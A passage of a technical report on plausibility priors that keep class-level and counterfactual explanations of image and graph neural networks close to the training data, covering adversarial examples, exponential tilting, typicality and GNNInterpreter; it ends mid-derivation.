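# Keeping explanations of neural networks close to the training data: plausibility priors for graphs and images

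## Why explanations drift away from the data

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a molecule, to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns to do this from labelled examples, which are used to adjust a very large number of weights. A person who reads those weights learns almost nothing about why the network prefers one class to another, so researchers in explainable AI have developed many kinds of explanation. Some explanations are themselves inputs, such as an artificial image that the network scores very highly as "bell pepper", or a copy of a patient's scan altered just enough to change the diagnosis. A program finds these inputs by searching for a high score, but if that is the only criterion, the results tend to look like nothing in the training data. A plausibility prior is whatever the researcher adds to the search to keep its result close to that data.

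### Classifiers and their explanations

A network works in layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, and the list at an inner layer is the network's embedding of the input. The final layer turns the last embedding into one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits $s_1,\dots,s_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

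The target-class score is either the logit or the probability of the class being explained. A probability can rise merely because the logits of the other classes fall. For that reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the logit when they made early class images for a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. But as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, an image that maximises the "hartebeest" logit will probably raise the "impala" logit as well, perhaps even higher, and then it shows little that is specific to hartebeests.

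Graphs need a different kind of network, called a graph neural network (GNN). A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them; in a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. An adjacency matrix $A$ of zeros and ones records which pairs are joined, and a feature matrix $X$ records what each node is, for instance carbon or oxygen. A GNN starts with the node features and repeats a step called message passing, in which each node combines its neighbours' vectors and uses the result to update its own. In symbols, $H^{i} = f(H^{i-1}, A, Z)$ with $H^0 = X$, where $H^i$ holds the node vectors after round $i$ and $Z$ holds any edge features. After three rounds, a node's vector depends on everything within three edges of it.

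To classify a whole graph, the network then combines the node vectors into a single graph embedding, often by taking their mean, and ordinary layers compute the logits from that embedding. One classifier that Wang and Shen (2022) try to explain in *GNNInterpreter* has three message-passing layers with 64 numbers per node, mean pooling, and two ordinary layers at the end. Averaging discards information, so two quite different graphs can have nearly the same embedding.

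This report covers three kinds of explanations of such networks. A class-level explanation, which Wang and Shen call model-level, is a generated input that shows what the network associates with a class, and it isn't tied to a particular example. A counterfactual explanation starts from a given input and changes it until the prediction changes. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) require that the prediction change, the alteration be small, and the altered image remain realistic. An explanation subgraph is the part of a given graph said to account for its prediction. A subgraph of a molecule can drift from the data even though all its atoms come from a real molecule, because the usual way to check it is to delete the rest of the graph and run the network on the fragment, which need not resemble any molecule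 in the training set.

### The unconstrained search

The simplest recipe for a class-level explanation is to find the input with the highest target-class score:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x s_c(x)$$

For images, the standard method is gradient ascent. The program starts from a random image $x_0$, computes how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it:

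$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial s_c(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The calculation is much like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. When Nguyen and colleagues ran it for the bell pepper class of an ImageNet network, they got high-frequency noise that the network classified as a bell pepper, though no one would see a pepper in it.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed that networks can confidently label images that people cannot recognise. They evolved images for a small network trained on MNIST handwritten digits by mutating pixels at random and keeping changes that raised the network's confidence in some digit. Within 50 generations, every run had produced static that the network labelled as a digit with at least 99.99% confidence. Random pixel changes worked less well on an ImageNet network. After 20,000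 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. A different encoding, which favours symmetry and repetition, raised the median to 88.11% in 5,000 generations. Those images were still unrecognisable, but they contained some features of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". Gradient ascent also produced images with 99.99% confidence.

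Fooling a neural network hardly requires a search. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to an MNIST network. The network gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those mistakes. A radial basis function network, whose response fades with distance from stored points, made no such mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the geometric structure in the evolved images came from the search procedure, since shapeless noise fools the network just as well. Similarly, the appearance of any generated explanation depends partly on how someone searched for it.

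### Why the network gives no resistance

The unconstrained objective has no term that refers to the data. Training pushes the network towards correct scores on the training examples, and scores for nearby inputs are usually correct too, but the network must also output scores for inputs far from any example. In Nguyen and colleagues' account, a classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given an input, and so divides the entire input space among the classes, including images of pure noise. A class's region can be far larger than the part its examples fill, and a point deep inside the region gets high confidence however far it lies from any real image. A model of $p(x)$, the probability of the input itself, could in principle flag such a point as improbable, but a classifier doesn't contain one.

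Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions and that within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that an input scaled up indefinitely eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there on, the logits change at constant and, under a mild condition, different rates, so the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit and its softmax probability tends to 1. This holds for almost every direction. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image therefore cannot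 be scaled up indefinitely.

An image search does not have to go far, though. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study a small network whose training inputs all lie in a flat subspace of the input space. Each training step changes a first-layer weight vector by a combination of training inputs. Those inputs have no component perpendicular to the subspace, so the perpendicular part of the weights never changes and keeps the random values it had before training. It still affects the score. If the input has $d$ dimensions, $\ell$ of them off the data, and $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active, then with high probability the gradient in the off-data directions has length at least

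$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

The bound is about 0.47 when half the neurons are active and nine tenths of the dimensions are off the data. It does not shrink as the dimension grows, but the length of a typical input increases, so a comparatively small step off the data can change the output. Gradient ascent will take such steps because it follows weights that training left unchanged. The proof covers only two-layer networks with a fixed output layer and flat data, though the experiments suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. Using smaller initial weights or penalizing large weights reduces the effect.

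The same weakness produces adversarial examples. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make a network output a chosen label. They found changes too slight to see that made a network label a varied set of previously correctly classified pictures "ostrich". Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes can have a large effect, using a linear score $w \cdot x$ with $n$ inputs and weights of average absolute value $m$. If every input shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,000 pixel values, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the score rises by 10.5, which is enough to overturn most classifications.

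Szegedy's problem of finding the smallest change that yields a chosen label is almost identical to the definition of a counterfactual explanation. Oueslati and colleagues observe that, without a plausibility requirement, the search for a counterfactual can therefore become an adversarial attack. A small alteration to the image changes the prediction, but the user learns nothing about which visible features would have to differ.

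Another approach is to change the network. Nguyen and colleagues retrained theirs with the fooling images in an extra class. On MNIST, 15 rounds of this made no difference, but on ImageNet the median confidence on newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise and on the worst-case inputs near it, which lowered confidence on several kinds of image unlike the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proved that a suitable extra class comes to dominate the original ones far from the data. These methods don't help explain a network already in use, because they change it. A guarantee about distant inputs also doesn't cover adversarial inputs near the data. In 2026, Oueslati and colleagues still treat adversarial susceptibility as the central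 obstacle for image counterfactuals, and report that networks trained to resist attacks are often significantly less accurate.

### The data manifold and the general objective

Researchers often describe realistic inputs as lying on a data manifold, a surface with few dimensions within the much larger space of possible inputs. Some evidence supports this description. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but Melamed and colleagues found that 86 directions capture 90% of the variance in the dataset and 153 capture 95%. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, the figures are 98 and 216.

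Still, the manifold is an idealisation. Those counts come from a method that fits only flat subspaces, and most points in the fitted subspace are not digits or photographs either. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) adds that one cannot compute the number of off-manifold dimensions exactly for a real dataset, and that the usual approximation can misclassify off-manifold directions as on-manifold when the manifold is curved. Graph edges are either present or absent, so a smooth surface is at best a metaphor for graph data. "Data manifold" is therefore often a loose name for the region the training distribution covers.

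Most methods for staying in that region fit one template:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, s_c(x) + \lambda\, P(x) \,\big]$$

Here $P(x)$ measures plausibility, and $\lambda$ sets the prior's weight relative to the target-class score. With $\lambda = 0$ the search is unconstrained again. Simonyan and colleagues used $P(x) = -\lVert x \rVert^2$, which penalises large pixel values. Their training images were centred on zero, so the penalty pulled the result towards the average image. This prior is weak because faint static satisfies it as well as a faint photograph does. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the method in 2014, regularisation made the images more recognisable but slightly lowered the network's confidence. Wang and Shen saw a stronger effect on molecules, where dropping their prior raised the logit but removed the chemical group that matters most.

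Plausibility here means how typical an input is of the training distribution. Some papers on graph explanations instead use the word for agreement with human annotations, such as a chemist's marking of the relevant atoms. An explanation can match the chemist's marking and still be an impossible molecule.

One objection to the whole approach comes from Offert (2017), whose *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* calls the natural-image prior a "pre-interpretation" because it expresses the network's inner state in terms of natural images before anyone has looked at it. The noise does accurately show what raises the score. Wang and Shen's answer is that a noisy optimum is mathematically legitimate but may reveal little about how the network reasons over real data. That answer is sound if the user cares about real data. It is less helpful to someone worried about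 attacks, and it leaves open how much of a realistic explanation comes from the network and how much from the prior.

### Two datasets and two distances

Much of the work on graphs uses MUTAG, a collection of small molecules labelled by whether they cause genetic mutations. The molecules average about 18 atoms and 20 bonds. Carbon rings are common in both classes, but mutagens tend to have more NO₂ groups (a nitrogen atom with two oxygens). A credible class-level explanation for "mutagen" should therefore contain NO₂.

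Wang and Shen checked that their classifier used NO₂ groups as evidence of mutagenicity. They attached 15 atoms in five groups of three to each of 1,000 small random graphs and varied how many of the groups were NO₂. The average predicted probability of "mutagen" was 1.6% with no NO₂ groups, 8.1% with two, 60.0% with four and 92.9% with five. The network evidently adds up evidence from these groups and defaults to "nonmutagen" without it, so an explanation of the nonmutagen class may have no distinctive pattern to show. The test graphs were not real molecules, so the test also relies on the network's behaviour away from its training data.

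Motif is synthetic. Wang and Shen built it from the Rome dataset, a collection of 11,534 graphs with 10 to 100 nodes, by colouring the nodes at random and joining a small planted shape to each graph by a single edge. The shape decides the label:

- House, a square with a triangular roof
- House-X, the same with both diagonals of the square drawn in
- Complete-4, four nodes all joined to one another
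- Complete-5, five nodes all joined to one another
- Others, one of these shapes with an edge missing

The finished graphs average 57 nodes and 77 edges. Motif is attractive because the shape that determines the label is known. Experiments are still needed to tell whether a network with 99.64% test accuracy has learned that exact shape or a looser pattern that usually occurs with it.

To judge whether generated explanations resemble data, researchers often compare two sets of samples. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) introduced in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, is the largest difference between the average values that any function from a chosen class takes on the two distributions. A kernel $k$, a measure of similarity between two items, fixes the class of functions, and the squared distance becomes

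$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)]$$

where $X, X'$ are independent draws from one distribution and $Y, Y'$ from the other: similarity within each set, minus similarity across them. With a Gaussian kernel it is zero only if the distributions are the same. You, Ying and colleagues (2018), in *GraphRNN*, brought MMD to the evaluation of generated graphs. There the items are usually summary statistics, such as how many edges each node has, so a good value vouches only for the statistics someone chose.

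For images the common measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). It passes real and generated images through Inception, an existing image classifier, and compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the resulting features:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

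The subscripts stand for real and generated. Lower values mean a closer match on both measures. Both measures describe whole sets of samples, so a good value does not guarantee that any single explanation is close to the real data.

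## The trade-off between class evidence and plausibility

The general objective adds a plausibility measure $P(x)$, weighted by $\lambda$, to the target-class score. Bayes' rule suggests what that measure should be. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of the data and $p(c \mid x)$ the probability that the network gives to class $c$ for the input $x$. Then the density of inputs belonging to the class is

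$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(c)}$$

Since $p(c)$ is the same for every input, the densest input of the class is the one that maximises $\log p(c \mid x) + \log p(x)$. A weight on the second term gives the Bayesian form of the objective:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\log p(c \mid x) + \lambda \log p(x)\big]$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ follows Bayes' rule exactly, and other values shift the balance between evidence and plausibility. The network supplies only the class evidence. This evidence and a model of the data together describe what the class would look like if the network's labels were correct.

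### One best input

Nguyen and colleagues interpret several older methods as choices of $p(x)$. Gradient ascent without an explicit prior corresponds to a uniform distribution, in which all images are equally probable. Nearly all of these images are static, so a search that ends in static is consistent with this prior. The penalty that Simonyan and colleagues put on large pixel values corresponds to a Gaussian prior, because the log density of a standard Gaussian is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2$ plus a constant.

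With a Gaussian prior and a linear score $s(x) = w \cdot x$, one can solve the problem by hand. The objective is $w \cdot x - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2$, its gradient is $w - \lambda x$, and the gradient vanishes at

$$x^* = \frac{w}{\lambda}$$

The best input always points along $w$, and $\lambda$ sets only its distance from the origin. Halving $\lambda$ doubles both this distance and the score, which is $\lVert w \rVert^2/\lambda$. Both grow without bound as $\lambda$ falls to zero, so the score alone gives no sensible point at which to stop lowering $\lambda$.

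The choice between a logit and a log probability changes how quickly the optimum moves away from the origin as $\lambda$ shrinks. Suppose there are two classes, $w \cdot x$ is the difference between their logits, and $w$ has length 1. At $\lambda = 0.01$, maximising the logit difference puts the optimum 100 units from the origin, while maximising the log probability puts it only 3.4 units away. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the distances are 1,000 and 5.2. The log probability can never exceed zero, so moving further out soon adds little to it, although its optimum also goes to infinity as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

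Nguyen and colleagues favour the log probability for another reason. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla s_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla s_k$$

where $s_k$ and $p_k$ are the logit and probability of class $k$. A change that raises every logit equally therefore earns nothing. The gradient of the probability itself is the same expression multiplied by $p_c$, so it almost vanishes at a random starting image to which the network gives the class a probability near zero. That may be why early attempts to maximise the probability directly worked poorly.

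### From one input to a distribution

A single image cannot show the range of inputs that a network accepts as a bell pepper. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore look for the distribution $q$ of inputs that is closest to the data distribution $p$ while its average score reaches some level $m$. They developed the theory for feature activations inside an image network, but the derivation holds for any numerical score, including a class logit.

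They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q - \log p\big]$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $q$ favours inputs that are rare under $p$. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Among all distributions with an average score of at least $m$, the one with the smallest divergence is

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[e^{\beta s(x)}\big]$$

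Statisticians call this exponential tilting. It multiplies each input's original density by a factor that grows with the input's score, and $Z$ rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one.

The proof is short. Because $\log(q_\beta/p) = \beta s - \log Z$, any candidate $q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] - \log Z(\beta)$$

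The first term on the right is never negative, and the second is at least $\beta m$ for any permitted candidate. The left side is therefore at least $\beta m - \log Z(\beta)$. The tilted distribution attains this bound when its average score is $m$, and every other permitted candidate gives a larger value.

The average score under $q_\beta$ rises with $\beta$ at a rate equal to the variance of the score, so the right $\beta$ can be found by bisection. If the data already reach the required average, $\beta$ is zero and the solution is $p$ itself. This assumes that $Z$ is finite, which is true for a continuous score on images with bounded pixel values.

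The peak of $q_\beta$ is the input that maximises $\beta s(x) + \log p(x)$. Dividing by $\beta$ gives $s(x) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log p(x)$, which is the earlier objective with prior weight $\lambda = 1/\beta$. Raising the required average score by a small amount increases the divergence from the data by $\beta$ nats per unit of score, so at $\lambda = 0.5$ each further unit adds about 2 nats. If the score is $\log p(c \mid x)$ and $\beta = 1$, the tilted distribution is exactly $p(x \mid c)$, by Bayes' rule.

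Tilting can also be pictured as filtering batches of inputs. If we draw many large batches from the data and keep only the batches whose average score reaches $m$, the inputs in them behave more and more like independent draws from the closest permitted distribution as the batches grow. Here that distribution is $q_\beta$. *Information from coincidences* (2026) describes this result, which is called Gibbs conditioning.

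### Hard and soft constraints

A more familiar approach is to test each input separately and keep only those scoring above a threshold $\tau$. Researchers do roughly this when they show the highest-scoring images in a dataset. Zhou and colleagues call the threshold on each input a hard constraint and the requirement on the average a soft one. Under a hard constraint, the closest distribution to $p$ is $p$ restricted to the inputs above the threshold and rescaled. Its KL divergence from $p$ is $-\log P(s > \tau)$, where $P(s > \tau)$ is the share of the data above the threshold.

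A one-dimensional example shows the difference between the soft and hard solutions. Suppose the data follow a standard normal distribution, the score is $s(x) = x$, and the average score must be 2. Multiplying the normal density by $e^{\beta x}$ and normalizing shifts its mean to $\beta$ and leaves its variance at 1, so the soft solution is $N(2, 1)$ with $\beta = 2$. Here $\log Z = \beta^2/2 = 2$, so the KL divergence from the data distribution is $2 \times 2 - 2 = 2$ nats. The hard solution keeps only values above a cutoff, which must be about 1.57 for those values to average 2. Only 5.8% of the data lie above that point, so the KL divergence is $-\log 0.058$, or about 2.85 nats.

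At the same average score, the soft solution $q_\beta$ is always at least as close to $p$ as the hard distribution is. This is because $q_\beta$ is the closest to $p$ of all the distributions that meet the soft requirement, and the hard distribution is one of them. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two are equally close only when they are the same distribution.

They also identify two weaknesses of thresholds. One is boundary bias, a tendency for the surviving inputs to crowd just above the cut. For a narrow band of width $\delta$, the share of survivors inside the band is about $h(\tau)\,\delta$, where

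$$h(\tau) = \frac{f(\tau)}{\int_\tau^\infty f(u)\,du}$$

and $f$ is the density of scores in the data. Tilting multiplies $f(u)$ by $e^{\beta u}$, which favours the higher scores and so lowers this ratio. In the normal example, 18% of the inputs above 1.57 score less than 1.67 under the hard rule. Under the soft rule, the figure among inputs above 1.57 is 6%. Someone looking at the hard rule's selection would see many examples that only just qualified.

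The hard rule's other weakness is instability. Raising its threshold slightly leaves the inputs between the old and new cuts with zero probability, so the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is infinite. This overstates the change, because the divergence in the opposite direction is finite and can be tiny. Total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, is a fairer measure. Raising the required average from 2 to 2.1 moves 21% of the probability under the hard rule and 4% under the soft one. For normally distributed scores, Zhou and colleagues show that the hard rule becomes more sensitive as the required average rises, while the soft rule's sensitivity stays constant.

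They tested these predictions on a mixture of four Gaussian clusters in the plane, centred at $(\pm 2, \pm 2)$ with a standard deviation of 0.8. The score depended only on direction, rising from 0 along the upper-right diagonal to 8 in the opposite direction. At each target, they tuned the threshold and $\beta$ until both distributions had the same average score.

| Average score | Rule | Total variation from the data | Share within 0.05 above the cut | Total variation after raising the average by 0.08 |
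|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | Hard | 0.2030 | 0.0103 | 0.0168 |
| 5 | Soft | 0.1499 | 0.0101 | 0.0126 |
| 6 | Hard | 0.4183 | 0.0140 | 0.0319 |
| 6 | Soft | 0.3137 | 0.0104 | 0.0147 |
| 7 | Hard | 0.6198 | 0.0186 | 0.0346 |
| 7 | Soft | 0.5095 | 0.0083 | 0.0187 |

The soft rule did better on every measure, though boundary bias hardly differed at an average of 5. The smaller total variation in the first column is mildly informative, since the theorem concerns KL divergence and doesn't guarantee it. But the test used two dimensions and a density known exactly. For photographs or molecules, $p$ must be estimated, and errors in the estimate could easily outweigh the differences in the table.

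Holding the average fixed also favours the soft rule in this comparison, because sometimes each individual input has to meet the requirement. A third of the samples from $N(2,1)$ score below 1.57 and about 2% score below zero, so a reader shown a few samples could see one with no evidence for the class. A good average over many samples also does not ensure that any one counterfactual explanation changes the prediction.

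### Why the most probable input need not be typical

So far, we have used $\log p(x)$ to measure plausibility. In high dimensions, though, the input with the highest density can be unlike anything one would draw from the distribution.

A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value is an independent standard normal variable, the density is highest at the origin, where every value is zero. The squared length of a sample is a sum of 3,072 squares, each averaging 1, so a typical length is $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, give or take about 0.7. The log density at the origin is about 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample, yet samples practically never land there. By a bound in Zhou and colleagues' paper, the probability that a sample is even within half the typical distance from the origin is below $e^{-432}$, or about $10^{-187}$.

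This happens because the amount of space at distance $r$ from the origin grows as $r^{3071}$, while the density falls as $e^{-r^2/2}$. Their product is tiny near the origin, where there is hardly any space, and peaks near 55. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but no sample resembles it.

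Graphs behave similarly. Random graphs the size of a typical MUTAG molecule, with 18 nodes and a probability of 0.13 for each of the 153 possible edges, average about 20 edges. But the single most probable graph has no edges, because each edge is more likely to be absent than present. This empty graph turns up about once in two billion draws.

Information theorists define the typical set as the inputs whose negative log density is close to its average over the distribution, the entropy $H$. For a single input, the condition is

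$$\big|-\log p(x) - H\big| \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a chosen tolerance. For the Gaussian above, this selects a thin shell at a radius of about 55. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed the typical set as an explanation for some odd behaviour in models that generate images. One such model, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to its own training images, yet never generated a house number. Another, trained on pictures of clothing, gave its highest density to an all-black image, which it never generated either.

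Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, have the same property. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, steered several of them towards regions of high density. This produced blurry pictures or cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. In a test on CIFAR-10, none of 512 ordinary samples at each noise level had a density as high as the steered image. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its density. On faces, the model's density estimate also had a 97% correlation with how little information an image contained, measured by compressed file size. However, six sevenths of those images had been deliberately blurred, so the correlation may be weaker among unaltered photographs.

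Later models show a similar ordering. In *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), the most probable samples from a model of ImageNet typically show a single object on a plain background, and the least probable are full of dense texture. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) reports that real photographs span a broad range of densities, with sparse, simple scenes at the high end, rather than all lying on one thin shell as samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian nearly do. Maximising density therefore pulls an explanation towards the plainest photographs, and possibly towards images plainer than any real photograph.

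Asking for the usual log density instead of the highest doesn't solve the problem by itself. In the Gaussian example, an image whose 3,072 values all equal 1 has a length of exactly $\sqrt{3072}$ and therefore an ordinary density, but it is a flat patch of one shade, whereas real samples look like static. *StressDream* (2026) notes that a typical sample has many statistics near their expected values, and likelihood is only one of them. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) concluded that nobody had yet made typicality work for judging single inputs from general distributions. *SCOPED* (2025) has since introduced a single-input test for diffusion models, with a cut-off calibrated on data known to be ordinary.

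### Searching for a maximum and sampling

Many explanation methods still search for a maximum. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximises a sum of neuron activations minus a weighted penalty, and GNNInterpreter searches for a graph that combines a high class score with an embedding close to the class average. Zhou and colleagues point out that any such penalty $R(x)$ with weight $\lambda$ acts as a prior proportional to $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$, whether or not anyone intended it as a model of the data. These methods return the peak of the resulting distribution.

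Even a perfect search for that peak can return an atypical input. In the linear Gaussian case with 3,072 dimensions, $\lambda$ could be chosen so that the optimum $w/\lambda$ has length 55, the typical length of an input. But the optimum would lie entirely along $w$, so its score would be 55 standard deviations above the average over the data. Adding a little randomness to the search does not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues show that the random displacement would have to be about as large as the typical radius for the results to cover typical inputs.

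Their comparison of the approaches on the four-cluster mixture is weaker evidence than this argument. Regularised optimisation ended far from the data, as we would expect with a badly chosen prior. The penalty they used simply favoured a larger vertical coordinate, which has nothing to do with the clusters.

One advantage of maximisation is that its results can be easier to read. If $w$ has length 1 and the average score is 2, the tilted distribution is a Gaussian centred on $2w$, which is also the optimum of the search at $\lambda = 0.5$. The optimum shows only the direction $w$. A sample contains the same shift of 2 units plus random variation of length 55, and one would have to average about 768 samples to make the remaining noise as small as the shift. Photographs have far more structure than this Gaussian example, so the evidence in a sampled photograph may be quite visible. Still, an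 exaggerated image may immediately show a common feature that the viewer might otherwise have to work out from a set of typical inputs.

A sampler can use almost the same procedure as a search. Nguyen and colleagues write the update as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p(c \mid x_t) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log p(x_t) + \epsilon_3 z_t$$

where $z_t$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise. The $\epsilon_1$ step moves towards the class and the $\epsilon_2$ step towards realistic images. Without noise, the procedure climbs to a peak of the Bayesian objective with $\lambda = \epsilon_2/\epsilon_1$. If the steps are small and $\epsilon_3^2 = 2\epsilon_2$, it instead draws approximate samples from the tilted distribution with $\beta = \epsilon_1/\epsilon_2$. Less noise than that keeps the results closer to the peaks. Nguyen and colleagues describe the noise as a small amount added for diversity,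 so a method of this form may well fall somewhere between searching and sampling.

Reweighting a dataset of real inputs in proportion to $e^{\beta s(x)}$ avoids the need to generate new ones, but it works only when $\beta$ is small. With normally distributed scores, the effective size of the weighted dataset is roughly $e^{-\beta^2}$ times its original size. At $\beta = 2$, ten thousand images are equivalent to about 180. At $\beta = 4$, the effective size of even a million images is less than one, and the one or two top-scoring images dominate the result. Samplers such as Zhou and colleagues' EnergyDPS therefore use a diffusion model as $p$, which can generate new inputs where the dataset has too few.

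The choice of $p$ limits what an explanation can contain. Tilting multiplies the prior density, so an input with zero density under $p$ keeps zero density no matter how high its score or how large $\beta$ is. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior over natural images may miss unnatural-looking evidence that the network uses. A search with a weak prior would be more likely to find such evidence, but it would also return a lot of static.

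## Graph explanations held near a class's average embedding

Exponential tilting needs a model of the data, but the first class-level explanations of GNNs did not use one. *XGNN* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2020) relied on rules that a person writes in advance. Wang and Shen built GNNInterpreter to replace those rules with the class's average embedding, which the classifier already provides.

### Rules written by hand

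XGNN builds a graph one edge at a time by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to prefer the ones that earn a high reward. For molecules, the program usually starts from a single carbon atom. Each step either joins two existing nodes or attaches a new one. The reward for a step that leads to graph $G$ is

$$R = \Big(p_c(G) - \tfrac{1}{K}\Big) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(p_c(\hat G_j) - \tfrac{1}{K}\Big) + \lambda R_{\text{rules}}$$

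where $p_c$ is the network's probability for the target class and $K$ is the number of classes. The graphs $\hat G_1,\dots,\hat G_m$ are ten trial completions of $G$, so the middle term estimates how well the unfinished graph will turn out.

The rules allow at most one edge between two nodes and cap the number of nodes. In a molecule, an atom also can't have more neighbours than its valency, the number of bonds it can form. Yuan and colleagues first tried the method on synthetic graphs with and without cycles, where breaking a rule subtracted one point from the reward. With two classes, the first two terms of the reward add up to at most 1, so the reward for a step that broke a rule was at most zero. The program undid every step with a negative reward. On MUTAG, any violation set the reward to −1, regardless of the class score.

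The resulting mutagen explanations contained carbon rings and NO₂ groups, as a chemist would expect. But Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs may not be real compounds, because the only chemistry in the rules is valency. For example, five carbon atoms all bonded to one another satisfy every rule, since each has four neighbours, but they hardly make a plausible molecule. This graph is also non-planar, meaning it can't be drawn on paper without edges crossing. Non-planar graphs are uncommon in chemistry. *On GNN explanability with activation rules* (2024) found some among XGNN's output and judged the output not realistic enough.

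More rules would help with molecules, but Wang and Shen object that writing them is slow and takes expertise that may not be available. For many datasets, nobody can state the rules as a program. It would be hard to say, for example, what makes a graph of a social network valid.

### The class average as a substitute

GNNInterpreter's objective has the general form from earlier, with the logit $s_c$ as evidence and a comparison of embeddings as the plausibility measure:

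$$\max_G \; \Big[\, s_c(G) + \lambda \cos\!\big(h(G), \bar h_c\big) \Big], \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Here $h(G)$ is the network's embedding of the graph, and $\bar h_c$ is the mean embedding of all training graphs in the class. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. A prior like this, which compares an explanation's inner features with those of real examples, is called an embedding prior.

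The idea is that a network trained on molecules has learned something about what molecules look like, so a graph with a typical embedding should follow chemical rules that no one specified. Computing $\bar h_c$ takes only one pass through the training data, and no second model needs training. Wang and Shen set $\lambda = 1$ on every dataset except MUTAG, where they used 10 because molecules must follow stricter rules.

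Gradient ascent can't change a graph directly, because an edge is either present or absent. GNNInterpreter therefore searches over probabilities. It fixes a maximum number of nodes and gives each possible edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ its own probability $\theta_{ij}$. Each node also has a probability for every type, such as carbon or oxygen. It then maximises the average of the objective over graphs drawn from these probabilities, treating every edge and node as independent.

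To find out how that average responds to $\theta_{ij}$, the program must differentiate through a random draw. It does so with the Concrete distribution, a smooth stand-in for a coin toss. Let $\omega = \log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$ and let $\epsilon$ be a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The relaxed edge is

$$\tilde a = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\omega + \log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon)}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

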